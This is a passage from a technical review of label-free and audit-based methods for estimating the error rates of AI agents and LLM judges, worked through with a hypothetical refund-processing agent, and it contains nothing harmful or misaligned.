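A different failure occurs when all the models rely on the same misleading clue. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several image datasets. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could do well by using the background. Typically 90% of the training images followed such a pattern, but only half of the test images did. Accuracy on the two sets of images then followed a curve instead of a line, even after the probit transformation.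 Agreement followed another curve above it, so agreement-based estimates of accuracy were systematically too high. Models that used the background made the same mistakes, which counted as agreement. When the datasets had rare groups but no misleading clue, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer has several versions of the agent, all of which treat an "accepted" reply from the payment tool as proof that the customer will get the money. Of the 1,000 older labeled runs, 7% failed. This week the payment processor accepts more refunds that it never pays, but every version still confirms them, so the versions agree exactly as often as before. The agreement line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and a perfect fit. ALine-S therefore estimates an error rate of 7% when the true rate is 12%, and the check gives no warning.

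Agreement-on-the-line does not require fixed classes. The foundation-model experiments scored some answers by how much their words overlapped with the correct answer, and measured agreement by the overlap between two models' answers. To use the method on an agent's open-ended results, a retailer would need a similar measure that can compare a result with a correct one or with another agent's. It would also need at least three agents, and preferably many more, with a range of accuracies, all attempting the same old and new tasks without affecting real customers. The researchers left long written outputs for future study, and agent runs are harder to compare because they also involve tool calls and changing databases.

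### A critic trained to disagree

When underestimating the error would have serious consequences, an upper bound may be more useful than a best guess. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gets an upper bound by searching for a plausible set of labels under which the classifier would perform badly on the new data.

Let h be the classifier under evaluation and g any other classifier. As before, the source data are older and labeled, and the target data are new and unlabeled. The disagreement discrepancy is

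Δ(h, g) = disagreement of h and g on target data − their disagreement on source data

If g always gave the true label, its disagreement with h would be h's error. Therefore

target error = source error + Δ(h, truth)

Nobody can compute Δ(h, truth) without target labels. But Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true labels were not chosen to make this particular classifier fail. A second model trained for exactly that purpose, which they call a critic, should be able to find a discrepancy at least as large. They train the critic to give the same answers as h on the source data and different answers on the target data. Their key assumption is

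Δ(h, truth) ≤ Δ(h, critic)

If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. The last term allows for sampling error. Suppose a classifier errs on 7% of 1,000 source examples, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of those and on 15% of 10,000 target examples. The discrepancy is 12 points. With δ = 0.05 the sampling term is 7.8 points, so the target error is at most about 27%.

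A critic that could assign any label to any input would disagree with the classifier on all the target data, making the bound useless. A critic that is too simple might miss a real problem, and the bound would be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which compute weighted sums of either the classifier's logits or its internal features. They cite earlier experiments in which such linear functions were accurate even after large shifts. But apart from sampling error, the bound is valid exactly when their assumption is true, so confirming the assumption for a particular shift requires target labels.

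Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method, DIS², on 11 image datasets with many different shifts. These are the results for ordinary training methods, with δ = 0.01:

| Method | Average miss, in points | Shifts where the error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| DIS², logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| DIS², internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
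| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

An estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low would score about 50% in the last column. AC, DoC and ATC scored far lower, so they usually underestimated the error. DIS² with the sampling term almost never underestimated it, but its bounds were often well above the actual error.

The bound's coverage was lower for classifiers trained to make source and target data look alike inside the network, as Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted. This training also makes it harder for a critic to treat the two datasets differently, so the discrepancy the critic finds may be too small. For these classifiers, the bound based on logits was valid for only 75% of shifts.

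Researchers train the critic with a smooth substitute for the disagreement count, called a surrogate loss, because the count itself doesn't show which small changes to the critic would help. In December 2025, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that two common surrogates, including the one in DIS², can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes. More data and a more flexible critic would not necessarily solve the problem. The resulting discrepancy can be too small, so the supposed upper bound can fall below the true error.

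The mistake occurs where source and target data overlap. Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of image is 80% as common in the source data as in the target data. A critic that disagreed with the classifier on these images would increase the discrepancy, because it would add more disagreement on the target data than on the source data. But the critic that minimizes the DIS² surrogate agrees with the classifier on them. With ten classes, this happens when an image is between about 56% and 100% as common in the source data as in the target.

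Marchant and colleagues designed a new loss that lowers the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer without specifying which other answer the critic should prefer. They reran the earlier experiments on 130 combinations of shifts and models, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. The resulting bounds were more reliable for most values of δ, but for small values, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than δ allows, whichever loss was used. A better loss can help find the best critic of a given kind, but even that critic may not satisfy the assumption about the true labels.

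The retailer could apply the method to the refund agent by treating each closing message as a classification of the run as "refunded" or "not refunded". With only two classes, the old and new losses are equivalent, so the 2025 correction makes no difference. The messages were wrong in 1% of the older runs and are wrong in 6% of this week's, an increase of five points. If the critic's only input is the log, and this week's logs look just like the old ones, any critic disagrees with the messages equally often in both periods, so the discrepancy is zero.

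The bound on wrong messages is the old 1% plus the sampling term of 7.8 points, or 8.8%. Adding the 6% of runs with admitted failures gives a maximum error rate of 14.8%. This exceeds the true rate of 12% only because the sampling term is so large. With 100,000 labeled old runs and 100,000 new ones, the sampling term would shrink to 0.9 points and the maximum to 7.9%, which is below the true rate. The bound would then be wrong because the assumption about the critic is false, and more data doesn't correct that.

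For agents with open-ended outputs, a critic would have trouble proposing a different correct result for every task. It is more practical to bound the mistakes of a judge that labels each run a success or a failure. The agent's error rate cannot exceed the share of runs that the judge labels failures plus the share that it misclassifies. Bounding the judge's mistakes would require labeled older runs, a standard of success that has not changed, and a representation of each run in which new kinds of failure look different from successes. The refund agent's log lacks such a representation. The payment processor's records might provide one, but the retailer could use those records to label the runs directly.

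## Agreement among language models and their shared mistakes

An organization can ask several language models to judge each run and estimate the error rate from how often their verdicts match. The verdicts alone are compatible with any error rate, but they determine the error rate if the judges make mistakes independently. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, so it is easy to see how much shared mistakes distort the estimate.

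### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose three judges label runs as successes or failures. Judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the run succeeded or failed, and the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each other pair has an equation of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that include judge 1 and dividing by the third removes the other two judges:

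(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The right side contains only agreement rates, which need no labels. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of runs, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. (A judge that is right 10% of the time would also fit, so the user has to assume that the judges are better than guessing.)

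If three judges are each right on 80% of runs and err independently, each pair agrees on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of runs, and the formula correctly estimates their accuracy at 80%. Now suppose that all three are wrong together on 10% of runs and err independently on the rest. To remain 80% accurate overall, each must be right on 89% of the other runs. Agreement between each pair then rises to 82%, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 90%. This puts their error rate at 10%, half the true 20%.

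Overestimating the judges' accuracy can make the agent look worse than it is. Suppose the agent fails 12% of its runs and the judges are 80% accurate on both successes and failures. They will mark about 27% of the runs as failures. Correcting that figure for 80% accuracy recovers the 12%, but correcting it for an assumed 90% accuracy gives about 22%, because the calculation then counts some of the judges' errors as agent failures.

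For equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula's answer p̂ satisfies

(2p̂ − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4ρp(1 − p)

Any positive correlation therefore makes the formula overestimate the judges' accuracy. In the example, ρ is about 0.44. Differences in difficulty between runs are enough to cause this, even if the judges share no misconception. If half the runs are so easy that every judge gets them right, and the judges are independently 60% accurate on the other half, the formula gives an accuracy of 86% when the true figure is 80%.

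### The Dawid–Skene method

Real judges seldom have equal accuracy on successes and failures. Dawid and Skene's method gives each judge its own sensitivity and specificity, and it can handle more judges and more than two categories. It still assumes that the judges err independently. As Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) explain in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, analysts usually fit it with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the judges:

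1. Guess each run's probability of success, for instance from the share of judges that passed it.
2. Treat these probabilities as labels and use them to estimate the agent's accuracy θ and each judge's sensitivity s and specificity t.
3. Use θ, s and t to recalculate each run's probability of success.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the odds θ/(1 − θ) by s/(1 − t) for each judge that passed the run and by (1 − s)/t for each judge that failed it. None of the steps requires a label.

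Suppose the retailer has three judges read the refund agent's logs. Each judge marks as failed 95% of the runs where the agent admits failure and 2% of the runs where it confirms the refund. The 2% rate is the same for true and false confirmations because they look alike in the log. Given the closing message, the judges' verdicts are independent of each other.

Dawid–Skene fits these verdicts perfectly but estimates an error rate of 6%, when the true rate is 12%. It also estimates each judge's specificity at 95%, when the true figure is 48.5%, because the judges miss nearly all the false successes. The method separates runs with an admission from runs with a confirmation, rather than failed runs from successful ones. It gives a run that all three judges pass a success probability above 99.99%, but about 94% of such runs succeed. Adding more judges of this kind would not reveal the problem,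 because their verdicts would still be independent within each group.

### Mistakes shared by different models

When two language models both answer a question incorrectly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so using models from different companies may not make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement across more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models, the two agreed 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

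When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

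Two models' wrong answers can match more often than random choice would predict even if the models share no training data, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But an estimator based on agreement fails in the same way whichever of these causes the match.

These shared answers also distort evaluations in which one model's answers serve as the key for another's. The resulting error in the measured accuracy is

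measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of identical wrong answers − share that only the evaluated model gets right

Suppose one model's answers are used as the key for grading another, and both models are wrong on 15% of questions, giving the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The key then accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions. If it also rejects right answers on 5% of all questions, the evaluated model's measured error rate is four percentage points too low. Kim and colleagues found that such keys overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

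When two judges both give the wrong pass-or-fail verdict, they agree, so accuracy estimates based on agreement depend on how often judges are wrong on the same runs. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on mathematics and science problems. It averaged 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. Using models from different families instead of repeated samples from one model therefore removes less than a third of the correlation. If the true accuracy is 80%, the three-judge formula would return 91% at a correlation of 0.47 and 95% at 0.68. The correlation between judges of agent runs could be higher or lower, since judging a run is a different task from solving a problem.

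*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to judging. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 segments of mathematics tutoring and classified why the student had gone wrong. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human reference labels (0.52 to 0.60).

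Independent errors are very unlikely to produce this pattern. In the three-judge example, 2a₁₂ − 1 is the product of two numbers below 1, so two independent judges agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth. By the same reasoning, independent errors spread evenly over the categories would have given the three models a kappa of roughly 0.3 with each other. However, all three used the same codebook and worked examples, which probably increased their agreement. The human labels were also open to dispute, since the two raters initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 segments, for a kappa of 0.59, and settled those cases by discussion. The comparison therefore shows that the models share an interpretation that differs from the raters', but does not show that the raters were always right.

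### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling one model many times is easier than assembling a panel of models. Deployed agents sometimes give nearly identical answers each time, leaving little disagreement to measure, but even varied samples can agree on a wrong answer. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. They drew 50 samples per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

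The table compares the error rate implied by self-consistency (the share of samples that match the most common answer) with the actual error rate of the majority answers:

| Model | GPQA: estimated error | GPQA: actual error | AIME: estimated error | AIME: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 24% | 60% | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with step-by-step reasoning | 21% | 42% | 39% | 56% |
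| GPT-4.1 | 11% | 52% | 54% | 83% |

Every estimate is too low. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most on GPQA and had the largest gap there. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least four fifths of the samples agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Agreement still correlated with correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 across all the models and prompts.

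These models date from 2025, but a smaller test on 48 GPQA questions found the same pattern in the newer Claude Opus 4.7, which had an average agreement of 94% and an accuracy of 58%. Ding acknowledges that some of the answer keys may be wrong, but such errors probably don't fully explain gaps this large.

Models agreed partly because of an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose option D too rarely regardless of what D contained. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from different companies, were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). Their preferences for certain letters would have produced a match about 38% of the time.

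Fifty separate samples do not count as independent evidence if their errors are correlated across questions, even when the samples are independent on any one question. Suppose a model always answers 80% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 20%. No sample influences another, but any two samples agree on every question, so the three-judge formula returns an accuracy of 100%. Both the formula and Dawid–Skene require samples to be independent across all questions with the same true label, with easy and hard questions pooled together.

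In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the wrong agreement in Ding's data this explains. For each batch of 50 answers to a question where the majority was wrong, they used other batches on the same question to measure the model's accuracy and find its most common wrong answers. They then simulated independent answers that followed the same pattern, and compared the agreement in simulated and real wrong majorities.

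The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models the researchers sampled themselves, it reproduced nearly all of it. The difference between model families is hard to interpret because many people collected the GPT-4.1 answers using different prompts, while the open-weight models all received the same prompt. Either way, a stable preference for a wrong answer limits what more sampling can achieve. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, drawing 1,000 samples instead of 50 only estimates that rate more precisely. The decomposition also requires labels, because the researchers had to know which majority answers were wrong.

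Agents can also differ in the actions they take to reach an answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents, with ten runs per model on each question. The agents could only search, read a document or finish with an answer, so repeating a run had no side effects. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two distinct sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more.

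Difficulty explains much of this gap, since agents tend to be both consistent and correct on easy questions. On the hardest questions, which the models got right in fewer than 40% of runs, consistent behavior still went with higher accuracy, by 9 to 16 percentage points, when answers were compared more leniently. Under the original automatic scoring, it went with slightly lower accuracy for three of the four models. That scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases on these questions as wrong, but about 30% of those 52 answers were correct and just worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The other 70% were real errors that the agents repeated.

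Because of those repeated errors, taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. Their accepted answers were right 87% to 88% of the time, but they left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. The share of ten runs that agreed, used as an estimate of accuracy, had an expected calibration error of 0.09 to 0.17, depending on the model.

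### Predicting when a consensus is right

Consensus can still be useful when models make correlated errors, if someone can measure the correlation. Liu studied a voting method that needs no labels, in which each model on a panel solves a problem once without seeing the others' work and the most common answer wins. On a 2024 set of AIME problems, using the panel's vote to choose among 12 candidate solutions from one model gave the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the most common answer among the candidates themselves.

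Liu also derived a formula for how often the consensus is right. Its inputs are the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, the number of models M, and the share s of wrong answers that fall on one popular wrong answer. Each question has a difficulty drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose spread depends on ρ. The models then answer independently given that difficulty. The formula also gives the shared-error floor, which is the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer:

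floor = s^M × product over j = 0, …, M − 1 of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

Four models with 80% accuracy would all be wrong 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴) if they erred independently. With a correlation of 0.47 between their errors, the figure is 6.4%. The chance that all four give the same wrong answer is at least this figure multiplied by s⁴, where s is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular one. If s is one half, s⁴ is about 0.06 and the lower bound is 0.4%. Judges giving pass-or-fail verdicts have just one way to be wrong, so s is 1 and the lower bound is 6.4%. Consensus is therefore much safer evidence for a numerical answer than for a verdict on a run.

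Across seven benchmarks, the predicted accuracy of the consensus was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the predicted floor was off by 0.9 points. The largest miss was on 30 AIME problems from 2025, where the formula predicted 53% and the panel got 43%. These predictions allowed for several popular wrong answers. Allowing for only one gave a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro, where the actual figure was 14%.

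| Benchmark | All four models agree on a wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge with ten options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On GPQA, the panel agreed unanimously on only about 13% of questions and was wrong on nearly a quarter of those, so the 3% floor can make the risk look smaller than it is. Liu examined all six cases marked wrong and found that two were grading mistakes. In the other four, the models had followed the same habit. For example, the models all gave a heat of formation per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram.

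For code, Liu treated two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on the same inputs. When the whole panel agreed, its programs passed held-out tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the panel split.

To set a, ρ and s, an analyst must know which answers were wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred labeled problems are enough, and found that taking the distribution of wrong answers from other benchmarks did not make the predictions worse. But an analyst can measure the panel's error rate directly from those labeled problems. The formula is more useful for forecasting something the labels do not cover, such as the effect of adding a fifth model. The forecast applies to new problems only if accuracy and correlation stay the same.

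### Methods that set their parameters without labels

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrates confidence using agreement instead of labels. Its method, BASC, samples two answers to each of several hundred questions and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. A single pair is weak evidence about a question, but averaging over many questions with similar confidence scores shows how often answers with that score recur. BASC then fits a rising step function that converts scores into these rates. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

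Averaged over 36 combinations of models and datasets, BASC reduced expected calibration error from 0.197 for raw token probabilities to 0.083 when it learned a new score, and to 0.069 when it adjusted the token probabilities directly. The same procedure reached 0.051 when given correctness labels. The version that learned a new score had a calibration error of 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on factual and science questions, where agreement tracked correctness less closely.

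These results are good for a method that uses no labels, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the chance that the model would repeat its answer. Zollo and colleagues point out that a consistently wrong model will still receive high confidence. BASC also adds little to counting disagreements as a way to estimate the error rate. Its step function preserves the average, so on the questions used to fit it, the average confidence equals the share of pairs that matched. One minus that average is the disagreement rate between two samples, which was 6% for the refund agent's replayed requests.

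Balasubramanian and colleagues keep the aim of Dawid–Skene but drop the independence assumption. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbors. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern of votes, given the true label y, is proportional to

exp(sum over judges of hⱼJⱼ + sum over pairs of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

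The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote yes, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on the true label. If every W is zero, the judges are independent and the model reduces to Dawid–Skene. If Wⱼₖ is positive, the method does not count the votes of judges j and k as two separate pieces of evidence.

The pattern of agreement can be informative even when the individual votes are not. The researchers prove this for judges that each vote yes half the time regardless of the true label, but whose votes are strongly correlated for only one of the two labels. A method that assumes independence gets no information from such votes, while one that models the dependence becomes almost perfectly accurate as the number of judges grows.

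Their experiments used six judges from four companies and fitted every method except the simple majority vote by EM, without labels:

| Task | Ising model | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simple majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 79% | 72% | 69% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 68% | 61% | 60% |

Each percentage is the share of items that a method labeled correctly. The researchers did not test whether the methods correctly estimated the overall share of positive items, which is the equivalent of an agent's error rate.

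Modeling dependence also requires more judges. With three judges, the full Ising model has 13 unknowns and only seven observable quantities. With five judges, there are 31 of each, but the solution still may not be unique. Fitting the model doesn't require labels, but Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend using a small labeled set to check the result.

The refund agent shows why such a check matters. Dawid–Skene already fits the three judges' verdicts perfectly with an error rate of 6%, so an Ising model cannot fit them better, and nothing in the verdicts favors the true rate of 12% over 6%. On the retailer's 1,000 older labeled runs, Dawid–Skene would have given 6% when the true rate was 7%. Adding the missing percentage point to this week's estimate gives only 7%, which is too low because false successes have risen from 1% of runs to 6% since the retailer labeled the older ones.

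## Human audits of a random sample

In the refund agent's log, the 600 false successes look the same as the real ones, but an employee can tell them apart by looking up each payment with the outside processor. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen runs this way gives a useful estimate of the error rate. The estimate requires only a complete list of the week's runs, a random draw from that list and a correct label for each sampled run, with no assumptions about the agent.

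### Why random selection works, and what it costs

When n runs are drawn at random from N for an audit, each run has an n/N chance of being selected. A failed run adds 1/n to the sample's failure rate if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds (n/N) × (1/n) = 1/N, the same amount it adds to the true error rate. If 1,200 of 10,000 runs failed, the estimate is therefore exactly 12% on average, whatever made them fail.

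Suppose an audit of 200 of a week's 10,000 runs finds 24 failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* distinguishes what these labels show from what random sampling adds. The other 9,800 runs could all be successes or all be failures, so the labels alone are compatible with any error rate from 0.24% to 98.24%. The sample's failure rate of 12% is a good estimate because a random sample is unlikely to differ greatly from the whole week. If an employee had picked 200 convenient runs instead, the same labels would support only that wide range.

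For an error rate e, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

With 200 audits and a true rate of 12%, the margin is 4.5 percentage points. The retailer could report an error rate between about 7.5% and 16.5% after 20 hours of work, at six minutes per check. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, and a margin of one point takes about 4,060 audits, or 406 hours.

The calculation behind the figure of 4,060 audits assumes an unlimited supply of runs. But that many audits would cover 41% of the week's runs, leaving uncertainty only about the rest. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 − n/N), which reduces the number of audits needed to about 2,890. The correction applies only if the retailer wants the error rate for that week. To estimate how often the agent would fail on further requests of the same kind, the retailer still needs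 4,060 audits.

The size of the deployment otherwise has little effect on the margin of error. A company with a million runs a week would also get a margin of about 4.5 points from 200 audits, so as an agent handles more work, a smaller share of its runs needs to be audited for the same precision.

### Auditing in groups

A simple random sample of 200 would include about 12 admitted failures, and checking those tells the retailer almost nothing new. Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size:

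error rate = sum over groups of (N_j/N) × e_j

Here N_j is the number of runs in group j and e_j is its failure rate. The retailer can count all 600 admitted failures as failures and spend its 200 audits on the 9,400 confirmations. The estimate is then 0.06 + 0.94 × the share of audited confirmations that are false. The margin falls to about 3.2 points, which would otherwise take twice as many audits.

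Dividing the confirmations further helps if the groups fail at different rates. Suppose 2,000 confirmations involved a foreign currency and 400 of those were false, while 200 of the other 7,400 were false. Splitting the 200 audits in proportion to group size gives a margin of about 3.1 points. Neyman allocation, which minimizes the margin, splits them in proportion to N_j × √(e_j(1 − e_j)), where N_j is the size of group j and e_j is its error rate. That assigns 80 audits to the foreign-currency runs and 120 to the rest, for a margin of 2.8 points.

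The retailer doesn't know the failure rates before the audit, but it can first check a few runs in each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses ten per group and then allocates the remaining audits according to the results. Simply pooling the two rounds can bias the estimate, because the first-round results determine how many later audits each group gets. The paper's estimator treats the first-round results as known and uses only the second round to estimate the failure rate among each group's remaining runs.

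The researchers grouped answers by the model's stated confidence. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since they only sort the answers and the audits supply the failure rates. The researchers simulated 5,000 audits for each design, using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points under proportional allocation and 2.4 under Neyman allocation with the true rates. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence reduced the error about as much as adding roughly 50 labels would. Giving every group the same number of audits raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few high-confidence groups that got too few audits. The refund agent would gain less if its true and false confirmations had similar confidence scores.

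The paper also examined audits assisted by a language model judge. People label some of the answers to measure how often the judge is wrong, and a formula then corrects its verdicts on the rest. Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. Even under idealized conditions, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs on the text questions and for none on the questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, but correcting them would have taken four times as many human labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

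### Checking suspicious runs more often

A retailer may prefer to spend more audits on runs that look suspicious, which also uncovers more failures to repair. The estimate stays unbiased if every run has a known chance of selection above zero and each failure counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

error rate = (1/N) × sum over audited failures of 1/(chance of selecting that run)

Suppose the retailer checks one in 20 of the foreign-currency confirmations and one in 100 of the others. It finds 20 failures in 100 foreign-currency audits and 2 failures in 74 audits of the others. Each foreign-currency failure represents 20 runs and each of the others represents 100, so the estimate is (20 × 20) + (2 × 100) = 600 false successes. Adding the failures the agent reported gives the correct rate of 12%. Without the weights, the retailer would estimate from 22 failures in 174 audits that 12.6%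 of confirmations are false, about twice the true share.

Large weights make the estimate less stable. Finding one more failure among the 74 ordinary confirmations would raise the estimated error rate by one percentage point.

Many companies review only the runs that a customer complained about or that a detector flagged. Weighting can't correct for this, because the other runs have no chance of being selected. Suppose employees checked all 2,000 foreign-currency confirmations and nothing else. They would find 400 failures, which with the 600 admitted ones come to 10% of the week's runs. Any number of the remaining 7,400 runs could have failed, so the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 84%. The failure rate among the reviewed runs can't be used instead, because it rises whenever flagging improves, even if the agent stays the same. Adding a small random sample of the unflagged runs would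 fix this.

### Stopping an audit early

An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the number of audits is fixed in advance. Fixing it can waste work if the answer is clear after the first hundred. But a manager who recalculates the interval after every audit, and stops once it excludes some target, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to be misled by an unusual streak.

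A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) builds one from imaginary bets. For each candidate error rate, say 10%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on every audit at odds that would be fair if the rate were 10%. With one possible bet, a failure multiplies the money by 1.9 and a success by 0.9. If the rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler should not expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $40 is then at most 1 in 40. If the gambler reaches $40, the auditor rejects 10%. A second gambler bets in the other direction, so the total chance of ever rejecting the true rate is at most 5%. The remaining candidates form the interval.

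The method also chooses which group to sample next, favoring large groups whose results are hard to predict. Each audit then corrects a running prediction:

estimate from one audit = predicted error rate + M/(Nπ) × (result − predicted rate for the group)

M is the number of unaudited runs in the group, π is the chance of sampling that group, and the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Wrong predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate. For example, suppose the prediction is 12% overall and 20% for the 2,000 foreign-currency confirmations, which the auditor samples half the time. M/(Nπ) is then 0.4, so a failure in this group gives an estimate of 44% and a success gives 4%. If the group's true failure rate is 30%, its estimates average 16%. If the predictions for all other runs are right, estimates from those runs average 12%. The overall average is then 14%, which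 is the true error rate because the foreign-currency runs contain 200 more failures than predicted.

The researchers replayed audits on four datasets in which people had already corrected the labels. The table gives the median number of audits needed for a margin of two points at 95.5% confidence:

| Dataset | New method, favoring uncertain groups | New method, uniform sampling | Earlier confidence sequence | Ordinary interval, size fixed in advance |
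|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife records from Kenya | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N, small photographs | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet, photographs | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL, names in news text | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

The comparison favors the ordinary interval because its sample size was calculated from the true variance, which an auditor would not know. Even so, the new method needed less than half as many audits as the ordinary interval on the wildlife records, where errors clustered at particular camera stations. It needed roughly twice as many on the last two datasets, and choosing the groups carefully saved few audits on names in news text. The tests used dataset labels rather than agent runs, and a retailer would benefit only if its own groups differed in error rate as much as the camera stations did.

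The same paper shows why it is risky to check intervals without this guarantee while the audits are still running. Lin and colleagues used a Bayesian model to estimate the diversity of Kenyan wildlife, which took only 250 audits. The interval contained the true value when the audits stopped in 96 of 100 simulations, but it did so at every check along the way in only 71.

### When the reviewers are wrong

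More audits reduce sampling error but not the reviewers' own mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives a correction, though it does not test it on real reviewers. Let s_H be the share of successful runs that reviewers pass and α_H the share of failed runs that they wrongly pass. The share of runs they pass overall, r, is

r = s_H θ + α_H(1 − θ)

and so the agent's accuracy is

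θ = (r − α_H)/(s_H − α_H)

If the refund agent's reviewers pass 98% of successes (s = 0.98) and reject 75% of failures (t = 0.75), they will pass 89.2% of runs. The uncorrected error rate would be 10.8%, and the formula corrects it to 12%. METR adjusted its maintainers' verdicts by dividing each score by the acceptance rate for human patches, which is equivalent to using this formula with t set to 1.

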